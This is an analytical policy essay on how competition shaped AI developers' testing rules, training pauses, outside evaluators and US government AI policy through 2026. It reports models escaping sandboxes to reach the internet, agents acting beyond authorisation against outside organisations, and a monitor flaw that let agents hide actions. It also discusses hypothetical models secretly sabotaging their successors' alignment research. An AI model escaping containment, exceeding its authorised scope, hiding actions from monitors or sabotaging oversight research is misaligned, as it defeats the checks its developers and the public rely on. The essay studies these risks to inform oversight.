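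MacAskill wanted this near-monopoly partly so that the project could slow down when AI began to improve very quickly. He thought that pauses of even a few months each might be very valuable. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits if they did not attack it or train large models of their own. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this could reduce enmity, because those countries would lose less if the project succeeded.

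The US would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the US would have to persuade five of the other eight. But MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the condition about founders. It also lets companies buy up to 23% of the shares without getting votes. If they bought the full 23%, and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone too.

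MacAskill's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not starting a new training run. For alignment, this is a surprising gap, because a misaligned model could help build its successor without being deployed publicly. Members would have to agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, and that policy could restrict training. But adding training runs to the list would more directly let the other countries insist on a check.

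Unlike the American designs, this one also has physical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the US. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model weights. An American president who declared an emergency could not remove these safeguards by signing an order or replacing a board.

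MacAskill was not confident in the plan. He worried about slow, poor decisions and about how unusual the arrangement would be. After first writing it, he became more hesitant about an international project, partly because he came to think ordinary commercial incentives were more likely to solve alignment. He also suspected that the US would never let other governments switch off its data centres. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own chips. If the US owned half of the chips and every ally destroyed the rest, the earlier relation between computing power and research speed suggests that the US could still do research about 70% as fast, so its allies could slow it down in an emergency but not stop it.

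## How race pressure has changed companies' testing and safety rules

American AI companies currently decide when to train their next models, under safety policies that they wrote and can change. No national project or international board makes that decision for them. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their policies to account for rivals that might be less careful. But in the second half of 2026, both paused some training for days or weeks, so competition has not prevented every delay.

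### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier. The most likely reason is commercial competition, because OpenAI was by then selling its models against several American rivals, but the shorter reviews do not prove this.

A shorter review is not necessarily worse, either. Under the safety policy OpenAI adopted that month, every new frontier model it plans to release goes through automated tests, and experts investigate further if OpenAI's safety advisers want more evidence. Running those tests in parallel would save time without weakening the review much, except for failures that are slow to appear.

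In that policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company also reserved the right to change its safeguards if a rival developed or released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that this had happened. It could then make the change only if:

- it judged that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledged the change;
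- it kept its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shared information to support that claim.

OpenAI justified the clause on the grounds that a rival's careless release could raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own precautions could achieve. The clause does not mention China and would apply equally to an American competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to it at the time.

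The reasoning works better for misuse than for misalignment. If criminals can already get help from a rival's model, OpenAI may prevent little harm by refusing to help them. But a rival's carelessness does not make it safer for OpenAI to let a misaligned model work on its successor. The clause covers every category of danger that OpenAI formally tracks, including AI that improves itself. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk might stop it from using the clause for self-improvement, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had risen.

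Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety measures fell behind. This requirement applied regardless of what other companies did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem. It argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition"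 and a lack of effective regulation. These explanations seem mainly about commercial rivals, though the same argument would apply to a careless Chinese company.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
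- *Its rivals are careful.* Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors who have developed, or will soon develop" such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic uses "highly capable" to mean roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's promises do not cover a rival that is both close behind and careless, which is how people who see AI as a race usually describe China. Anthropic could still choose to wait in that situation, but it has not promised to.

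The first promise also depends on Anthropic's own lead, not America's. If China were seven months behind Anthropic but OpenAI only one, the promise would not apply, because OpenAI would soon have a similar model. Competition at home can therefore prevent Anthropic from using a national lead for safety. The appendix of commitments about competitors was still in version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic adopted in July.

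Anthropic has loosened some rules for reasons other than competition. In October 2024, it began allowing six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to develop better tests. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect models against any employee working for a foreign state. It said that, for the dangers it was then guarding against, people were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. A company worried mainly about China would probably have strengthened that protection.

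Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including any unreleased ones that do large-scale research without human involvement. These reports are useful for model-by-model alignment because they cover the models that could sabotage their successors.

### What made companies stop

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several stops.

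| What stopped | For how long | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
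| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its frontier models, and its own use of them | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Its researchers had raised safety concerns |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI described its first research shutdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, it shut down any research in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restored the work piece by piece, with better barriers between systems, and moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

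Before the attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run and test that used tools. It now requires this monitoring for all its more capable models. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

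OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Scott Alexander had put the cost of tests, audits and similar rules at about 2% of the cost of training. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that careful development could cost considerably more than he assumed.

While the largest run was on hold, OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved and to gather more evidence that they were aligned. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. Of all the pauses that summer, this one came closest to the model-by-model plan, because OpenAI waited for evidence about its models' behaviour, as well as for stronger barriers, before taking the next step.

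During its 11-day training pause in September, OpenAI worked mostly on containing its models. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. In response, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they found ways to reach the internet through previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then patched the software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

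Eleven days was enough for these repairs, but it was shorter than Anthropic's 14-day wait and much shorter than the twelve-week step imagined earlier. The repairs made it harder for a misaligned model to escape, but OpenAI would have learned little from them about why a model might try to escape or whether its next model would be more likely to try.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

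In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced its own stop, which also halted its outside cybersecurity tests. By late November it was still improving its reinforcement learning environments, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Incidents like these put unusual pressure on a company because they have victims. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But outsiders have no reason to complain when a model quietly spoils the research on its successor. Companies that stop only after incidents may therefore become much better at containing their models while learning little about the failures that matter most for the next generation of models.

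The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September because its researchers were worried, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found a warning sign and delayed the release, as the bumpers procedure requires. But it shelved only the public release, which may not slow work on the next model.

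These stops reduced the US lead over China by very little. OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. Even if all American progress had stopped for those 25 days while China moved at nine-tenths of the usual American speed, China would have gained about three weeks, roughly a tenth of a seven-month lead. Other American companies could have gained more on OpenAI, because they started much closer to it.

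### Employees and embedded evaluators

A company that stops alone risks falling behind its competitors, so people inside the companies also looked for ways to slow down together. One attempt was *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter to the US government that more than 1,100 of them signed.

Others had already resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Two weeks earlier, Joe Benton had left its safety team to work on independent evaluations, as Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. A letter lets people raise similar concerns without giving up their jobs or their influence over the work. But this letter asked the government to act when Trump opposed a slowdown, and it did not commit any of the signatories' employers to wait in the meantime.

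The companies have made more progress with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-level access. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in his September essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

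The terms of publication were harder to settle. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic has since agreed that it cannot veto METR's findings about risk. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

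Such reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's safety arguments, as METR did before it had staff inside Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed little risk through AI research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked one way AI could substantially accelerate AI research.

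*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI research by AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. The article is hostile and is not a reliable source on its own. If it is right, Anthropic would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help. Anthropic may also be close to having a "highly capable" model as its own policy defines the term, although METR used a different comparison period.

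Freedom Bunker added that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting evaluators in, but thought they had not delivered the full access they promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Nothing in Anthropic's agreement with METR, as CNA described it, allows METR to stop a training run.

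Evaluators could make Anthropic's second promise to delay more likely to take effect. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors near the frontier are careful, and companies rarely have such evidence about each other. Evaluators who work inside OpenAI could provide some of it. But the condition also covers Chinese companies once they are near the frontier. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to "curb China's AI development", as quoted in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. Chinese companies are unlikely to let American evaluators in while their government takes that view.

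### Six weeks without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei published his second essay on pacing, which included a proposal for federal law. Parekh (2026), in his newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, summarised its five parts:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's release or its further training.
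- Embedded evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks.
- The waiting period would become compulsory for significantly more capable models.
- Above certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model unless their safety and security had improved to match.

Unlike a rule about public releases, most of these would apply to the steps between models.

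Mowshowitz supported much of this but doubted that it would constrain companies much. A company could meet the legal requirements with a risk assessment that revealed very little. He pointed out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another that it treats as its real policy. He also asked who would audit the assessments and decide whether they were good enough.

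Mowshowitz had a deeper objection to Amodei's belief that careful work can make the risks of AI very small. He replied that Amodei had not explained why he believed this, or how he would find out if he was wrong. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever stopped believing this. Mowshowitz also asked him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. The answer would show how much Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on China. If Chinese companies stopped too, Amodei could no longer object that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, though he could still point to the benefits of AI.

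Anthropic also adopted some measures without waiting for Congress. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it began the 14-day wait, which Amodei called an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was almost speechless at how short this wait was. He calculated that if people lose control of AI after six more generations, the waits would delay the disaster by 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, which is close to the extra year or two he had hoped for. Häggström thought Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on its competitors.

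Even 84 days is too high, because Anthropic can continue its research with its previous model during each wait. Häggström recognised this when he called his assumptions optimistic. Suppose research runs at 1.8 times the speed of people working alone with the old model, and would run at 2 times that speed with the new one. Anthropic then loses about a day and a half of progress in each 14-day wait, or about eight days over six generations.

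The two-week wait does not apply to safety and security research, so alignment researchers can use the best model before it starts to speed up capabilities research. But a new model would be used immediately for alignment research, where sabotage would do the most damage, so Anthropic would need to have its safeguards ready on the first day.

Anthropic delayed pretraining for much longer, moving the start for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

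If he is right, this is the clearest case so far of a company giving up part of its lead. Mathur reported his view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and usually six to 12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Amodei had argued that the lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down, but Anthropic's shorter lead over its American rivals limits it much more.

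The delay has other possible explanations. Freedom Bunker quoted a critic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and calling the delay restraint. The same article said that in October the company had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month and described it as protection against theft. That is consistent with Amodei's account but suggests that alignment was not the only reason, and perhaps not the main one. The summer's incidents may also have persuaded Anthropic to raise its standards, even if none of them directly caused this delay.

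Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh reported that shares in Anthropic, which had gone public on 19 November, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But if shareholders think caution protects the company from lawsuits and regulation, commercial pressure may sometimes favor taking more time.

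Most of the stops in 2026 show that an incident can force a company to wait. The six-week delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that a company can also choose to wait, at least when the wait is a few weeks and the company is at or near the front of the race. January will be a better test, because Anthropic has said it may extend the delay. If Anthropic does so while OpenAI or Google overtakes it, it will have put safety ahead of its position in the race. If Anthropic starts on time, outsiders will need METR's help to tell whether the new model's safeguards were ready or the company had only waited as long as it could without falling behind.

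## What governments have asked of AI developers in the name of national security

A government can make it easier or harder for a company to wait, because it writes the laws, is a large customer, and can negotiate with China, which companies cannot do on its behalf. Since 2025 the US government has asked several things of AI developers in the name of national security. It has backed its requests for speed with contracts but has mostly relied on companies to be careful voluntarily.

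| What the US government wants | From whom | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The newest models within 30 days of public release | Military suppliers | Possible loss of contracts |
| Permission for "any lawful use" | Military suppliers | Possible loss of contracts |
| Internal controls, a safety team, outside reviews and a board committee | Six companies that signed an accord | No legal penalty |
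| Reports of serious incidents | Possibly all leading developers | Officials have not decided |

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a Common Dreams opinion article hostile to the plan, quoted its demand for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the plan also recommended research into how models work internally and how people can keep control of them, partly because military commanders can hardly rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

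Less than six months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put much more weight on speed. Trump's government calls his department the Department of War. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, he told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth may not have meant the alignment of AI systems. He did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo "align" describes policies that agree with each other. He may have meant that offices should act before everyone has signed off. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, which reported that the Navy had copied the trade-off into its own strategy, took the phrase to be about AI systems. That reading seems more natural in a memo about adopting AI models, but one undefined phrase is weak evidence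 of a considered policy on alignment.

Hegseth wanted the military to be able to use new models within 30 days of their public release, and his orders made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials should remove as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can now waive any requirement that is not in statute.

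The 30 days begin when a company releases a model, so a developer could spend twelve weeks auditing it first and still meet the deadline. The rule puts more pressure on the military's own testers. If four suppliers each released a new model every three months, the testers would receive one about every 23 days and have 30 days to check it, so they would often be checking two at once. They would also miss any fault that takes six weeks of continuous use to appear.

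Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by how reliable the AI is. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how much AI helps a mission. But he ordered monthly reports on the speed of deployment and no comparable reports on reliability.

The Decoder reported that GenAI.mil, the department's main generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. That is about half of the department's three million staff, so a flaw in one widely used model could affect many decisions before anyone withdrew the model.

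Hegseth hoped that failures would speed up learning. That hope is reasonable for office software, and Bowman's plan also allows for some failures in early models. But the memo covers everything from office work to AI agents that help carry out attacks, and does not reduce the tolerance for error as models become more capable.

The memo does not mention AGI, and it contains no instruction for companies to train their next model sooner. It affects model-by-model alignment indirectly, because a large customer has told its suppliers that it values new models more than long tests.

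### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth also wanted models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government may treat a supplier this way for limiting how its products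 are used.

The two sides disagreed about what the military could do with a model, not about whether the model was aligned. A company could accept the "any lawful use" clause and still delay a model until it had been audited, because the clause applies only to models the company has delivered. But a supplier that has seen Anthropic punished for refusing may hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its newest model is not ready.

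The dispute also exposed a weakness in the idea that companies will restrain themselves. Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A company that depended on military contracts would find refusing much harder, and a centralized project would have no other customers.

### What the White House accord leaves out

Trump had little interest in a slowdown. When he met Xi Jinping in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also ruled out federal AI regulation, though some companies had asked for it.

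He offered a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to a November article by the Indian news agency IANS, each company promises in the one-page document to keep controls on its own work, run a safety team, let outsiders audit or evaluate it, and have a board committee check that it fixes its problems. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements.

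The timing of those audits would matter more to the model-by-model plan than their number. A company could keep all four promises and still let a new model work on its successor from its first day, a month before its audit. As IANS described it, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to prevent this, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's civilian board could have refused permission.

The promises might gain some force in other ways. A board committee that tracks repairs creates a record of what directors knew, which could matter in court after an accident. American consumer law also lets the Federal Trade Commission act against companies that deceive their customers, so a signatory that advertised audits it never carried out could face action by the commission. Both remedies would probably come too late if a misaligned model had already helped to train another.

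IANS, summarising a report by India Narrative, warned that the government would depend on companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems itself. The government has some of that ability, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek showed. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. But those agreements were voluntary, and testing whether a model would sabotage alignment research requires much deeper access, including to versions the developer never releases.

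On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. This makes it harder to distinguish today's chatbots from what researchers call "superintelligence", systems that would need far stricter checks. Official documents may now use one term for both. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. If Congress adopts a broad one, lawmakers will need another way to single out the models that warrant a pause.

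### Genesis, the Force, and a real AGI project

Two government programmes look at first like the start of a Manhattan Project for AGI. One is the Genesis Mission, which Trump compared to the Manhattan Project when he ordered it in November 2025. For the mission, the Department of Energy is building a platform that combines government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy and biotechnology. The order gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

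Harris and Harris had named the same department as the most likely owner of a superintelligence project, and the Pentagon also plans to use the platform. But Genesis is meant to apply AI to science. It does not pool the companies' chips, and its order gave the department no general power to approve or stop their training runs.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is a committee meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that it will not be a research laboratory.

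Clayton has 120 days to produce a report, which would make it due at the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the Force's charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The Force will also study whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to get past their safeguards. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that nothing released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

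Its membership suggests that arguments for moving quickly will get a sympathetic hearing. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". David Sacks, who takes part from outside government, concluded from a lead of six to nine months that every month counts. Emil Michael, one of the three vice chairs, is the Pentagon official whose office was required to set up the Barrier Removal Board. He is therefore responsible for removing slow military tests while also helping to decide what standards advanced models should meet. That experience may help him distinguish tests that find faults from those that waste time.

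Neither programme is close to a centralized AGI project, which would need pooled computing power, a budget to train frontier models, and a leader with authority over the companies' researchers. Hegseth's memo has a heading that places competition above "centralized planning", and it praises small teams that compete. Genesis could one day supply some of the computers and the Force some of the officials, but Congress would probably have to provide the money and most of the legal powers.

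For now, the US has several competing AI companies rather than a single national project. The government urges them to move fast for the country's sake, while each company still worries about the others. Hadshar and Davidson feared that a merged project would concentrate power, and the present arrangement mostly avoids that. But it also means that nobody can decide that the American lead is long enough for every company to stop and check its models.

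### Warning China when something goes wrong

The officials who talk about a race have also been discussing AI with China. Official talks resumed in May 2026, the first since 2024. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of a new dialogue, and Trump and Xi then agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

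The two governments then set the meeting for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Bessent had hoped to use it for more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help careful alignment more directly than a hotline, because a Chinese company close behind the US would have better tests for its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no mention of this work in China's public summary.

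The two governments have not publicly explained how the incident channel would operate, including who would staff it, which incidents would count, and what either side should do after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, pointed to similar gaps in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article carried by 华尔街见闻. The account wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, how quickly they must report an incident, and what happens if one of them fails to.

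The threshold for sending a notice is hard to choose. If every unauthorised action by OpenAI's agents had counted in 2026, officials would have received so many minor notices that they might have overlooked a serious one. But the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified if only deaths or major damage had counted. Kyle Chan suggested starting with incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a lower threshold, under which an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notice, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

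A warning also has to be believable. Suppose an American agent breaks into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that it was an accident. The US then notifies them that it was. If a government that had attacked deliberately would send the same notice half the time, the officials should raise their estimate only to 33%. If the notice includes technical records that an attacker could convincingly fake only one time in ten, they should raise it to 71%. Chan thought the two sides could begin by sharing technical information that isn't sensitive, though such information may be the least convincing.

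Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents. Without one, the US government could miss an incident and so fail to pass on a warning. The channel therefore gives the US a national-security reason to adopt the kind of reporting duty that the Super Intelligence Force is studying, which may turn out to be the channel's most useful effect.

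Even a good channel would probably not carry news of a model that quietly sabotages its successor. The model's developer might not notice the sabotage, and a government that learned of it would have strong reasons not to tell a rival.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this promise. China's account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), mentioned only the general aim of keeping AI under human control. Bessent's version would cover much more than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

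The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Hegseth's demand for speed encourages approving the whole operation at once. If AI agents propose 200 targets and an officer has an hour to review them, she has 18 seconds for each. A human would be involved, but she would have little chance of noticing the system's mistakes.

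Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that the US-China relationship could produce. The US leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Stafford and colleagues found roughly this kind of follower the most dangerous, so a channel that reduces misunderstandings could be valuable even if neither country slows down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

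### Whether military money would pay for the right checks

Some supporters of alignment research think the military could become its best customer. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that a commander cannot use an AI system that ignores orders or behaves unpredictably, so the country that aligns its models best will also get the most military value from them. On this view, a race between countries could lead to more funding for alignment research instead of crowding it out.

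Training models on people's judgements began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Rosenblatt expected further alignment work to produce similar gains.

The military needs reliable AI. Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon needs systems that stay within their intended use and do not behave erratically in the field. According to Intelligibberish's *The Pentagon Knows Its AI Can't Be Trusted. It's Deploying Anyway* (2026), a report by CNAS, a Washington defence research institute, found that military AI could pass safety tests and then go wrong in realistic scenarios. The blog presented Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment as the Pentagon's reply, though he had signed the memo before the report came out. If the finding is right, it gives the Pentagon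 a practical reason to pay for better tests.

The Federation of American Scientists wanted alignment with "mission-specific requirements", a narrower goal than aligning a model that will help build the next one. A model could follow every order in the field and still sabotage alignment research, which no military mission would test for.

Suppose developers produce 100 models. Eighty are aligned, ten are erratic, and ten behave well but would sabotage their successors. A military test catches nine of the erratic models and one of the saboteurs, and never rejects an aligned model. Of the 90 models that pass, nine are saboteurs. The share of bad models has fallen from 20% to 11%, but the share of saboteurs is still 10%. The test is useful to the Pentagon, but a developer who took a pass as evidence that a model was fit to do alignment research would be badly misled.

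The overlap could be larger than this example suggests. Armed forces worry about traitors and foreign back doors, so they would have reason to study whether an AI system might change sides and how it behaves when nobody is watching. Tests for a planted back door also have much in common with tests for a hidden aim that arose by accident. If the Pentagon paid for this research and let outside alignment researchers read the results, model-by-model alignment would benefit a great deal.

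In his memo, Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "objectivity", by which he largely meant the absence of ideological tuning, but none for honesty or for behaviour without supervision. Spending on security is more promising. He promised to work with other agencies on technical standards for secure data centres, and good standards could protect the US lead in AI from theft whatever the Pentagon thinks about alignment.

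Obedience can also work against careful development. Bowman wanted models that reliably let people correct them or switch them off, which is close to what a commander wants, but the two aims differ when the people in charge want to go faster. A perfectly obedient model would help its developers find problems, and it would also help an impatient official shorten the audit or write a convincing excuse for skipping it. The checks on the next model would then depend entirely on the judgement of whoever gave the orders.

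The Pentagon could reduce this problem by writing contracts that require suppliers to provide a safety case for the model they deliver and for any earlier model that did much of the work of building it. Suppliers would then have a commercial reason to check a model before it helped build the next one. The rule would also protect the military, since an earlier model could have planted a fault in the model the military buys.

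### After the midterm elections

Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 elections, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* noted. The new Congress meets in January, about a month before the Super Intelligence Force is likely to report. Democrats could call Clayton and the companies to testify in any chamber they control, and ask what the accord's signatories have done since September.

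Democrats disagree about how far to go. Lori Trahan complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would produce real protections. Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and wrote that this could not wait until 2027. Voters seem open to stronger rules. Common Dreams cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the autumn in which three in four Americans thought AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm.

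The race framing may survive a change of party, because many Republicans and Democrats are hostile to Beijing. Trump also keeps control of the Pentagon's contracts, the Force and the talks with China. He can veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

The annual defence bill may be Congress's best opportunity to set a minimum testing period, perhaps 60 days for any model that helps to plan military operations. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutory requirements, so Hegseth would have to give up his 30-day target for those models or persuade Congress to change the law. Congress could override a veto of the bill, as it did within days when Trump vetoed one in December 2020.
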